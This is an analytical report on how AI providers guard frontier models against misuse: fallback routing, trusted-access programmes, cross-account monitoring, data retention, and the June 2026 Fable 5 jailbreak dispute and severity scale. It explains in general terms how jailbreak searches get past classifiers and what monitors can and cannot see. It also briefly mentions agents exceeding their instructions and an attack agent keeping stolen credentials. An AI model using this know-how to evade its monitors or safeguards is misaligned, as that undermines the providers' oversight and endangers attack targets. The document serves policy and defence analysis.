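Let the stronger model's help with a harmful request be worth 1 to an attacker and the weaker model's help be worth *w*. If the classifier catches a share *t* of harmful requests and the weaker model answers all of those, the average help per request is

(1 − *t*) + *t* × *w*.

Suppose the classifier catches 95% of an attacker's requests and sends them to the weaker model. If that model is a tenth as useful to the attacker, he keeps about 15% of the help he would get without a classifier. If it is half as useful, he keeps about 53%. Raising the catch rate to 99% lowers these figures to about 11% and 51%, so a better classifier helps very little when the two models are close in ability.

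The first term, 1 − *t*, represents the requests that the classifier misses. Routing doesn't affect these requests, so a jailbreak that gets past the classifier reliably reaches the stronger model. The UK AI Security Institute's automated search found such jailbreaks for earlier classifiers.

Anthropic's launch tests are good evidence of a large gap in cybersecurity ability between Fable 5's underlying model and Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, which shares that underlying model, scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on skills such as exploit development. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, because its classifiers detected the cyber tasks and routed them to Opus 4.8. These results show that routing works on ordinary test tasks, but they are much weaker evidence that it works against an attacker who disguises his requests.

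The weaker model can still be useful to criminals. Trim, the Russian-speaking seller described earlier, chose Opus 4.8 for the most demanding work in his tool for finding flaws in websites. Axios wrote that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests it receives from Fable, which is too strong as a general claim. Routing can remove only the extra help that Fable would give.

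A more capable fallback model gives better answers to people the classifier wrongly flagged, but also to attackers it correctly flagged. Anthropic has since moved Fable's biology fallback from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, which should help researchers and narrows the capability gap between Fable and its fallback. It kept Opus 4.8 as the fallback for cybersecurity, where Opus 5 has a fallback of its own.

Routing also works on one request at a time. OpenAI's analysis of cyber threats to GPT-6 Astra notes that a user can combine individually permissible steps, across sessions and accounts, into a harmful project. With fallback, the stronger model would still answer every step that looks harmless, and the weaker model would answer the rest.

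### OpenAI's mixture of rerouting and blocking

OpenAI used a similar system for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early 2026 and the first it treated as having high cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, monitors sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. The checks applied largely to whole accounts, so a user could lose access to the newer model until they joined a trusted access programme. OpenAI planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases. It introduced notices of rerouting after the routing had begun, at first only in a test version of its command-line tool, though API logs showed which model had answered.

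With later models, OpenAI has more often stopped flagged requests. In its published example of GPT-5.5's default safeguards, a user asks for an exploit for a known flaw to test a fix. The user received a message that the chat had been flagged for possible cybersecurity risk and a suggestion to rephrase, but no answer from another model.

For higher-risk uses of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI has a system that pauses an answer when the model's activations look suspicious. A second check then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. This also reduces the harm of false flags, because a user cleared by the second check loses only a little time and still gets the stronger model's answer. But a user wrongly flagged by both checks gets no answer, whereas fallback would give them one from a less capable model.

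OpenAI still reroutes some requests. A current OpenAI help page warns approved security customers that they may see a message saying a request went to a fallback model to reduce the risk of cyber abuse, but it doesn't name the model. For the API, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes errors and temporary loss of access, but no fallback. For biological and chemical risks, the Astra system card describes refusals, blocks and bans, but no fallback to a weaker model.

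Google DeepMind also tested a cascade for Gemini that passed uncertain requests to a second model, but that model only judged them and never answered the user.

OpenAI's best-known routing system had a different purpose, which was to handle sensitive and emotional conversations with extra care. In September 2025, ChatGPT began switching some of these conversations to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system switched models temporarily, one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (quoted in Willison, 2025).

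The replacement was meant to behave better, not to know less, so the gap in ability was irrelevant. Users still objected. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that many paying customers wanted to stay with the model they had chosen, such as GPT-4o. For them, losing that choice was a drawback in itself, which comparing only the quality of answers would miss.

### Safety, capacity or cost?

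Providers also switch models for reasons unrelated to misuse. They may send easy questions to a cheaper model, or limit access to an expensive one when demand is high. A user who notices a worse answer often can't tell which of these has happened.

In August 2026, a user reported in the OpenAI forum thread *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch* that they had selected GPT-5.6 with extended thinking, but the server's data listed the much smaller GPT-5.5 mini. They had received no notice of a usage limit or fallback. In another thread, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, a user said the interface still showed the larger model's name on answers from the smaller one.

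OpenAI replied in the second thread that account activity can lead to temporary limits on models, even for paying subscribers, and that it could not give details of the checks. This suggests that at least some of the switches were restrictions on particular accounts and not a way to save money. But a few complaints aren't enough to tell how common the problem was, and the users couldn't verify the explanation. OpenAI may have had a good reason to withhold the details, since they would help people evade the checks.

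Individual users can't always tell from OpenAI's general guidance why their access is limited. *Troubleshooting model feature access* lists full capacity, usage limits, workspace permissions, suspected violations of the terms, security concerns and recent account changes as possible causes. Some of these come with a specific message, but for others the advice is to review the terms, secure the account and try again later.

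Fable's labels are better in this respect because users can see that a switch occurred and which model answered. Users may still doubt Anthropic's motives. Fable 5 cost twice as much as the company's Opus models at launch, so a switch on a fixed-price subscription probably saves Anthropic money even when the reason is safety. There is no evidence that Anthropic flags requests to save money.

One of Fable's categories, however, is partly commercial. According to the developer documentation, the restriction on frontier AI work covers requests that could help build competing models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict. Concerns about weapons and about competitors can therefore lead to the same kind of notice.

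### Trusted access for people with a legitimate need

Routing limits the damage from a classifier's mistakes, but a security professional whose request is flagged still doesn't get the stronger model. Trusted access programmes try to provide that access by checking who the user is.

Mythos 5 is Anthropic's most permissive version and does not have Fable 5's classifiers. Its first users included infrastructure providers and partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. At launch, Penn told Axios that Anthropic was working on a more standardised programme for vetted users but had no clear timeline.

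Other defenders can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which reduces cyber restrictions on Opus but not on Fable. Organisations already using Opus 4.8 through the programme can now use Opus 5, but not Opus 5.5, with fewer restrictions. A verified penetration tester whose requests Fable's classifiers keep flagging can therefore get more help with the same work from Opus, the weaker model. The Life Sciences Verification Program is more generous to biologists and gives verified organisations access to Anthropic's most capable models for internal research.

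OpenAI has built a larger system with more levels. In April 2026 it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model for vetted users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI expanded its Daybreak programme into two tiers in August, after many defenders had found that leading models often refused their requests.

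Daybreak Blue reduces refusals of defensive work on several general-purpose models. Daybreak Red is for approved organisations that do penetration testing or develop exploits with permission, and it adds specialised cyber models. According to OpenAI, approval takes effect only once the customer turns Daybreak on, and customers may not pass the access on to outside users. A separate programme covers biology research by vetted organisations.

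The effect on permitted work can be large. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 5% of tasks that involved writing a demonstration exploit under its standard safeguards and 90% with Daybreak Blue. For Astra, the share rose from 2.4% to 92%. But even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of arbitrary cyber requests, which suggests that the programme widens access to particular kinds of work without removing all safeguards.

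The Astra figures don't reflect what Daybreak Blue customers get. Before Astra's release, OpenAI planned to give the model's advanced cyber abilities first to a group of testers and then to Daybreak Blue customers. In November, Blue customers still had Astra's standard safeguards, and only Daybreak Red reduced the model's refusals. The same was true of GPT-6.2 Astra. Individuals normally can't apply for Red, so even an independent researcher who passes every check has to use a less capable model for the most sensitive work, much as a verified tester does at Anthropic.

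Verification creates its own weak points. Misuse already commonly involves stolen accounts, and a stolen account with trusted access would be worth more than an ordinary one. OpenAI therefore requires individual applicants to verify their identity and register a physical security key. It also found a technical error in its verification process, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again.

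Even a perfect identity check wouldn't show that a user has permission to attack a particular system. OpenAI requires such permission, but a verified professional can break the rules or misunderstand what a client has authorised. The company still monitors accounts in its trusted access programmes and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help.

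## Monitoring across many requests and accounts

A classifier that screens one request at a time doesn't take earlier jailbreak attempts into account. The UK AI Security Institute's search for jailbreaks needed hundreds of thousands of queries to get past classifiers at Anthropic and OpenAI, so anyone reviewing the whole series would have had plenty of time to notice it.

UK AISI doubts that better classifiers alone are enough, because the same search could find a new jailbreak after a provider blocks the old one. Providers can instead use batch-level monitoring to look for signs of the search.

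### What a provider can see over time

The simplest pattern is a burst of flags on one account. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests at random. An honest account that sends 1,000 requests will get one flag on average and has about a one in nine million chance of getting ten or more. Most single flags are wrong, but under these assumptions a burst almost never comes from an honest user.

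In practice, some users get more false flags than others. Google DeepMind's probe for Gemini wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions, so a security engineer who asked 1,000 such questions would get about 67 false flags. A provider that closed accounts based only on the number of flags would lock out many of the people who defend computer systems.

Near-duplicate prompts help distinguish the two cases. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one works. An engineer's flagged requests are more likely to concern different problems, although software that automatically retries refused requests also produces duplicates.

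Other patterns develop slowly and may not trigger any flags. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, describes someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and later, in another conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. Together, the conversations make an attack more plausible, but a penetration tester might ask the same questions, so the longer record doesn't establish whether the user has permission.

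An account's history is probably most useful when someone has stolen its credentials. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary individually. They may look very unusual compared with the owner's normal traffic.

Monitoring can also connect sessions and accounts. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that finding such misuse requires comparing data across time and accounts. The announcement doesn't explain how the company decides that accounts belong together, or how often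 it is wrong.

### Warnings, restrictions and bans

A provider can respond to a suspicious account in stages. Google's *Additional usage policies* for the Gemini API say that Google first emails the customer to ask about their use. It may then limit or suspend access and, for serious violations, permanently close the account and end access to other Google services. Starting with an email causes little trouble for a wrongly suspected customer, though it won't stop a determined attacker.

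OpenAI also uses evidence about how risky an account is, called trust signals, to decide which users get GPT-6 Astra's stricter refusals. A user wrongly rated as risky loses some help but keeps the account. This shows that OpenAI uses the ratings, but not how accurate they are.

There is good evidence that providers close accounts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites suspensions, and Anthropic banned the platform behind the chikungunya request.

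It is harder to establish how quickly providers act. The UK institute's accounts were exempt from bans, so its experiment couldn't measure how many flags an ordinary account can receive before the provider bans it. Providers have an obvious reason to keep that number secret.

### Review, retraining and sharing between companies

Before closing an account, a provider may want a person to check what the automated systems found. Google's reviewers can confirm or correct a classifier's decision on flagged content. Anthropic's self-assessment system, described earlier, helps choose which conversations reviewers see first, but the system's published results don't show how often human review leads to the right decision.

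Logs also help after someone finds a new jailbreak, because a provider can use the recorded prompts to retrain its classifiers. Anthropic and OpenAI developed specific countermeasures after the UK institute told them about its search. OpenAI retests Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, and Anthropic regularly updates its classifiers to reflect how people use its models.

These examples show that companies respond to jailbreaks, but not that they respond quickly. They don't include the time from discovery to fix or the success rate of the same attack after the fix. Anthropic took about two months to replace Fable 5's biology classifier, but that was a broad revision, and a fix for a single jailbreak could be much faster.

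The institute's disclosure is also an example of threat sharing through a government body that works with both companies. Cloud providers share information with developers too. Google says that, for advanced models from other companies, both it and the developer use automated tools to investigate the logs.

Neither example shows that rival developers warn one another about particular attackers. Such warnings could be useful, since people refused by one company can turn to another, as happened in the chikungunya case. But if companies share names, someone banned by mistake from one could be banned from several.

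### Charging for blocked requests

When Fable 5 launched, under the June 2026 billing rules, Anthropic did not charge for requests that its classifiers blocked before any output. These requests also did not count towards the customer's rate limit, the number of requests allowed in a given time. This was fair to people whose harmless requests were blocked, but it also meant that someone running an automated jailbreak search paid nothing for many failed attempts.

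Anthropic now charges for some blocked requests, which it says is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The charge applies to requests blocked for biology, frontier AI development or attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning. Blocked cyber requests remain free. Blocked requests in every category now count towards the rate limit.

The UK institute's 660,000 queries cost $330, or about 0.05 cents each. Suppose a provider billed every blocked request for 500 input tokens at $10 per million, the base price that Axios reports for Fable 5.1. Each blocked request would cost half a cent, and 660,000 would cost about $3,300. This is an illustration rather than an estimate of the cost of breaking Fable, because the institute attacked an earlier system and not every query in a search is blocked.

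A tenfold increase would discourage some casual attackers, but $3,300 is still a small sum for a well-funded group that wants a reusable jailbreak. Account closures could cost attackers much more, as in the earlier example, where replacing closed accounts added $13,200. Unlike account closures, the charge doesn't require the provider to work out who is an attacker.

Honest users also pay for blocked requests, for the same reason. If a customer sends a million requests of 500 tokens each and the classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of them, the customer would pay about $5 for the blocked requests, out of about $5,000 for all the input. That seems reasonable. But a biologist who submits a 100,000-token document would pay about $1 for a single refusal, and if a fallback model then answers, she pays for that answer as well.

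How fair the charge is therefore depends on how often the classifiers are wrong. Anthropic says on its help page that it chose the categories with the lowest false-positive rates, but in its developer documentation it refers to low *volumes* of false positives. If few customers ask about a subject, the classifier can wrongly flag a large share of their requests and still produce few false positives in total.

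The change to rate limits may matter as much as the price. An account limited to 50 requests a minute, for example, would need about nine days to send 660,000, which would give reviewers time to act before the search finished.

### The 30-day retention rule

Monitoring over time is difficult if the provider deletes prompts and answers immediately. Many business customers had negotiated zero data retention, under which the provider does not store this data. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic made 30-day retention mandatory for its Mythos-class models, which include the Fable models offered to the public.

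Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), an analysis by a business advisory firm, warned that the retention rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements for traffic to these models, with no way to opt out. The rule also applied when customers reached the models through another company's cloud. Users of Anthropic's consumer plans saw no change because the company already stored their conversations.

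According to Forrester, Anthropic promised not to train new models on the data or use it for anything except safety. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can get access in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each access.

Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. The company describes these exceptions as rare. But if its flags are wrong as often as those in the earlier example, most of the flagged conversations it keeps longer will be harmless.

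In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, but called it essential for detecting attacks that span many requests. Anthropic probably believes this, given the risk to its business, but it could be wrong about how much data it needs. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic argued for storing data "for a meaningful period of time" without explaining why that should be 30 days.

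### Customers' objections and the September alternative

Anthropic was right about the reaction. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models, and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them. She also writes that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. That claim is too broad, because the GDPR covers personal data and permits storage under certain conditions, but meeting those conditions can still be a serious obstacle.

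Many customers accepted the case for monitoring but objected to Anthropic holding the data. Companies that add a supplier with access to sensitive data may have to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts. Some must also follow rules about who may read privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and their own staff are already cleared to read them.

Anthropic also faced commercial pressure over the rule. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price* called it a "big unforced error" because OpenAI and other rivals still offered zero retention. The article quotes Aaron Levie, chief executive of the cloud storage company Box, who predicted that the rule would affect Anthropic's revenue and that the company would have to change course.

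On September 1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had developed with more than 100 customers. Businesses can keep the logs in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic. Warnings go directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. The service is free, but customers who store the logs pay their own cloud storage costs.

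The service entered public beta in November. According to Pogorelec, when the system detects a possible threat, it creates a "Safety Case" that the customer's security team can retrieve. The case contains no prompts or answers, so the team has to look those up in its own logs. The same monitoring can reveal AI agents that exceed their instructions, for instance by exploiting a flaw to get into an internal database.

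This arrangement suits cases of stolen credentials, because the customer is the victim and has a strong reason to investigate. But Help Net Security points out that customers' own security teams now have to deal with the warnings, which offer little protection if nobody reads them.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30-day retention as the default for all six Fable and Mythos models, including the two released in November, so Willing's headline that Anthropic dropped the requirement is overstated. Eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications while they wait for the new system. Anthropic's classifiers and enforcement still apply to these customers, and the company can withdraw the exemption.

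The temporary exemption is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement a few weeks earlier that retention was essential. The company may have judged that large, well-known businesses pose less risk, or accepted more risk to keep them as customers. Either way, it was less able to detect slow misuse on those accounts until the replacement was ready.

### How OpenAI and Google handle the same problem

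OpenAI announced its alternative on August 19, before Anthropic changed course. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. When these systems issue a warning, OpenAI sees only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer gets the full warning and can share the underlying conversations in an appeal.

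The table compares the main retention rules that apply to businesses and developers. Those for the Gemini API date from May 2026.

| Service | What the provider stores for abuse monitoring | Period | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable and Mythos models | All prompts and answers | 30 days by default | Eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention or keep the logs themselves |
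| OpenAI API | Logs that may contain prompts and answers | Up to 30 days by default | Approved customers can have their content left out |
| Gemini API | Prompts, context and answers | 55 days | None listed |
| Most Google models on Google Cloud | Prompts that need investigation after suspicious activity | Up to 90 days | Customers with a master agreement are exempt by default |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) on Google Cloud | Prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | No human review for customers with a master agreement |
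| Claude Fable and Mythos, and GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna, on Google Cloud | All prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Zero retention if the model's developer approves |

Google Cloud may keep suspicious prompts for 90 days, but it doesn't store all customers' traffic for most of its own models. The Gemini API's 55-day rule affects far more harmless conversations, despite the shorter period, because it covers every customer's prompts and answers.

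The difference between Anthropic and OpenAI is also smaller than it seemed in August. OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer, after written notice. It may then store that customer's content in encrypted form, with no human review unless the law requires it. It may also keep flagged content and let employees read it if this is necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI therefore makes exceptions to zero retention for customers it is worried about. Anthropic retains content unless it considers the customer eligible for an exception.

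### Privacy and detection

The case for retention is strongest for misuse that no single request reveals. A provider that deleted everything immediately would have found it very hard to tell the hacktivist's requests, described earlier, from those of the people whose keys he had stolen. According to Forrester, Anthropic also wants the data to reduce false positives. A reviewer who can read the context may clear an honest user whom a classifier wrongly flagged.

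Storing sensitive conversations also creates risks, because someone could steal them, a court could demand them, or the provider could change its policy and use them for something new. Almost all the people whose data a provider keeps have done nothing wrong. Customers also largely have to trust that keeping the data helps, since Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the number of attacks that the company caught only because it had kept the data.

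How much text a provider needs depends on what it is looking for. Even under zero-retention agreements, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which should be enough to notice a burst of flags. A provider can find near-duplicate prompts by comparing their fingerprints. Google's rules for its frontier models allow a version of this that uses anonymised "shingles", which are short overlapping pieces of text. A provider usually needs much more of the content to recognise a slow attack spread over many harmless-looking conversations.

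Automated jailbreak searches are a weaker argument for storing everyone's full conversations than espionage or stolen credentials, because they produce many flags and near-duplicates. Anthropic uses all three to justify its retention rule. To detect an automated search, a provider could start with flags and fingerprints and keep the full text only for accounts that look suspicious. It would lose some earlier conversations that it might want in an investigation, but it would store far less about everyone else.

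Keeping the logs with the customer is a good compromise for a bank with its own security team. "Zero retention" describes only what the AI company holds, so the data still exists and someone has to protect it. Willing advises buyers to ask whether the provider also keeps metadata and safety signals. People with personal accounts don't get this choice. OpenAI designed Private Safety Processing for eligible business and API customers and left the data settings for personal ChatGPT plans unchanged. Anthropic continues to store conversations from its consumer plans.

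## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Providers usually respond to a reported jailbreak by updating their classifiers or closing accounts, while other customers keep using the model. The one known exception is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic took offline worldwide three days after its release because the US government had restricted it over a jailbreak that Amazon reported.

### From launch to shutdown and back

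Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. A week earlier, an executive order had directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary arrangement for AI companies to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources as saying that officials had told Anthropic Fable 5 would be the first test of the order. Someone close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested the model and approved its release.

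Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found that they could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws by presenting the task as routine defensive work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the night of June 11. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of June 12 differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and provided no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

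The directive required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Since Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, it shut off both models for everyone.

*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Freifeld and Shepardson, Reuters) describes a copy of the letter. In it, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. One expert said the Commerce Department was using a power from a 2018 law for the first time. Other experts doubted that the power applied, because customers use AI models remotely and export regulations don't control remote access.

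On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, a little over 18 days after it went offline.

Mythos 5 came back first, although it has fewer safeguards. The government could approve each organisation that used Mythos 5, which it couldn't do for Fable 5's users. Officials seem to have trusted control over access more than the classifiers.

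### How serious was the jailbreak?

An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. Officials told Fox Business that the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. According to CyberScoop, the officials reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak Fable 5, foreign adversaries could too.

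That reasoning is sound if the jailbreak reached abilities that adversaries couldn't get elsewhere. Saying that it reached "Mythos" doesn't establish this, because every answer from Fable 5 comes from the model it shares with Mythos 5, including answers that a much weaker model could have given.

Anthropic argued that the findings were of this second kind. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, the company said that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The demonstration it had reviewed involved a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic later found in tests that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Haiku 4.5, one of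 the company's weakest.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and serves on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request. According to her account in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. It took several manual steps to turn the model's output into scripts that tested whether the repairs worked. Moussouris considered this routine defensive work, because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day.

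Moussouris's account is the most detailed available from outside the two companies, though Anthropic chose her and gave her the paper. More than 80 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris noted that her colleagues had not read the paper, so the letter shows how much defenders valued the model but adds no evidence about the paper's contents.

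Anthropic has the stronger case about what Amazon found, because no one has published an example of the jailbreak producing something that only a Mythos-class model could produce. But Anthropic's description of the jailbreak as minor deserves some doubt, because its own categories list exploit development as high-risk work that Fable 5 should block. The June 12 statement mentioned only identifying flaws, and Anthropic disclosed the exploit on June 30. Fable 5's safeguards had therefore failed to stop a task they were meant to stop, even if the result gave an attacker nothing new.

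The choice of code matters more, because a test on known and planted flaws that many models can find doesn't show whether the same technique could uncover more difficult ones. If the technique also worked on well-protected software, Fable 5 might have found flaws there that weaker models miss. Settling the question would require comparing the jailbroken Fable 5 with weaker models on much harder code, and neither Anthropic nor the government has published such a comparison.

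### Why this model and not others?

Officials should not have been surprised that someone could jailbreak Fable 5. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites Anthropic's safety document for the model, which reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long agent tasks within days. Anthropic still said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, so the institute's was presumably narrower.

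CNAS also notes that in April the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. The government did not restrict that model. Anthropic warned that if a narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, new releases would essentially stop across the industry.

The administration answered that other models were less capable than Mythos and so did not threaten national security. The distinction is reasonable, since a broad jailbreak of a weak model can matter less than a narrow jailbreak of a very strong one. But it applies only if the narrow jailbreak gives access to the stronger model's special abilities, and the government's case lacks public evidence on this point.

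Officials also accused Anthropic of recklessness and of dismissing their concerns. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything. CNAS's account gives some support to both sides. According to CNAS, the government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, but the severity of the problem "remains contested". It may be reasonable for a company to want evidence before shutting down a product within 90 minutes, and for a government to want access paused while it checks a report of a serious threat. There was no agreed procedure, so neither side could show that the other had broken a rule.

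### What the government and Amazon did not publish

Neither Amazon nor Anthropic appears to have published the paper that started the dispute. The legal site Just Security noted that the government had not published its order, reason or legal basis, and the public learned of the letter's contents through Anthropic and the press.

It is also unclear what the other companies found. Fox Business says Amazon and five others discovered a workaround, whereas Axios says only that at least five other companies called officials. The government's case would be much stronger than Anthropic's account suggests if several companies had independently obtained dangerous results, but the number of calls adds very little evidence if they were all passing on Amazon's finding.

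Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control agency, defended the decision before Congress in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. When asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department. He said that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

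Less than a day passed between Amazon's call and the letter, so any evaluation of the jailbreak itself must have been very quick. Officials may have assessed the model's abilities during testing before release, but knowing what an unrestricted model can do doesn't establish how much of that ability a particular jailbreak unlocks.

### The classifier that ended the dispute

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier on the behaviour described in Amazon's paper. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that answers in the remaining cases may contain some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

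The 99% figure covers one technique. Anthropic doesn't say how many different wordings it tried, and a classifier trained on known examples can do much worse on new ones, as Google DeepMind's probe did.

CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, their praise included the version that Amazon had bypassed. CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the controls, so it had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic, though the department may have wanted a way to end the dispute.

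The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how much more often. It classes debugging and fixing simple flaws as benign work that Fable 5 should allow, so the change moved the model further from the company's stated policy.

Moussouris had predicted that no one could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would only weaken the model for defenders. She seems to have been too pessimistic about blocking the reported technique, but right that defenders would end up with a weaker model. On July 2, the day after Fable 5 returned, she published a post arguing that the industry was still slowing down defenders.

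### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The dispute might have been shorter if the two sides had agreed on how to measure the severity of a jailbreak. In July Anthropic published a draft severity scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

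Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the results.

| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works on many kinds of attack | It works on only one flaw |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works within one or two tries and needs little skill | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
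| Discoverability | The technique is already public | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

The total sets a minimum level. Reviewers may assign a higher one if they think the formula understates the danger, for example because the provider can't fix the problem soon or because the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. A public prompt that disables safeguards across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, and help with a standard tutorial example of a database attack is rated CJS-0.

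If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or public it is. In the Log4Shell example from the first section, the same output therefore scores zero once other tools can match it.

The same rule would probably have settled the June case in Anthropic's favour, because if weaker models could match everything in Amazon's paper, the capability gain and the rating were both zero. But if the technique could also uncover flaws that no other model can find, the capability gain would be high. The overall rating could then have been severe, because the technique was also simple to use and press coverage soon made it public. To settle the rating, someone still has to compare the models on harder code, and the result may depend on who chooses the code.

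Adding the scores can also produce odd rankings. If every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, a jailbreak that scores 1 on capability gain and 4 on each of the other three axes would total 13. One that scores 4 on capability gain and 1 on each of the others would total only 7, although it might be far more valuable to a foreign intelligence service with skilled staff. Reviewers could raise the second rating, but the final level would then depend more on their judgement than on the formula.

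The moving baseline measures what one model adds to the tools already available, so a jailbreak can score zero because other companies' safeguards are weak. This makes sense when deciding whether to withdraw a single model, because attackers would switch to another, but it is less suitable for measuring the harm that AI models do together, since each provider could correctly report that its own model added nothing.

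### Criticism and a later proposal

*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, compares the draft with CVSS, the long-established scale for rating software flaws from 0 to 10. Many organisations used CVSS scores to decide which flaws to repair first, even though the scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. The newsletter cites research that found choosing repairs by CVSS score alone was no better than choosing at random.

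Its author thinks the jailbreak scale could repeat this mistake, because it leaves out what the jailbroken model can do in a particular setting. The same technique is far more dangerous against an agent with access to a company's live systems than against a customer-service chatbot. This is a good objection for businesses that run AI agents, but it matters less in a case like Fable 5's, where the worry was that people would use their own accounts to attack others.

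He also objects to AI companies owning a scale that rates their own products, and would prefer an independent body to own it, such as OWASP, a non-profit that sets software security standards. He has a stake in this because he helped found OWASP's competing project. His objection is still strong, because the main evidence that the June jailbreak gave attackers nothing new came from Anthropic's own tests, and under Anthropic's scale that evidence would have reduced the rating to zero.

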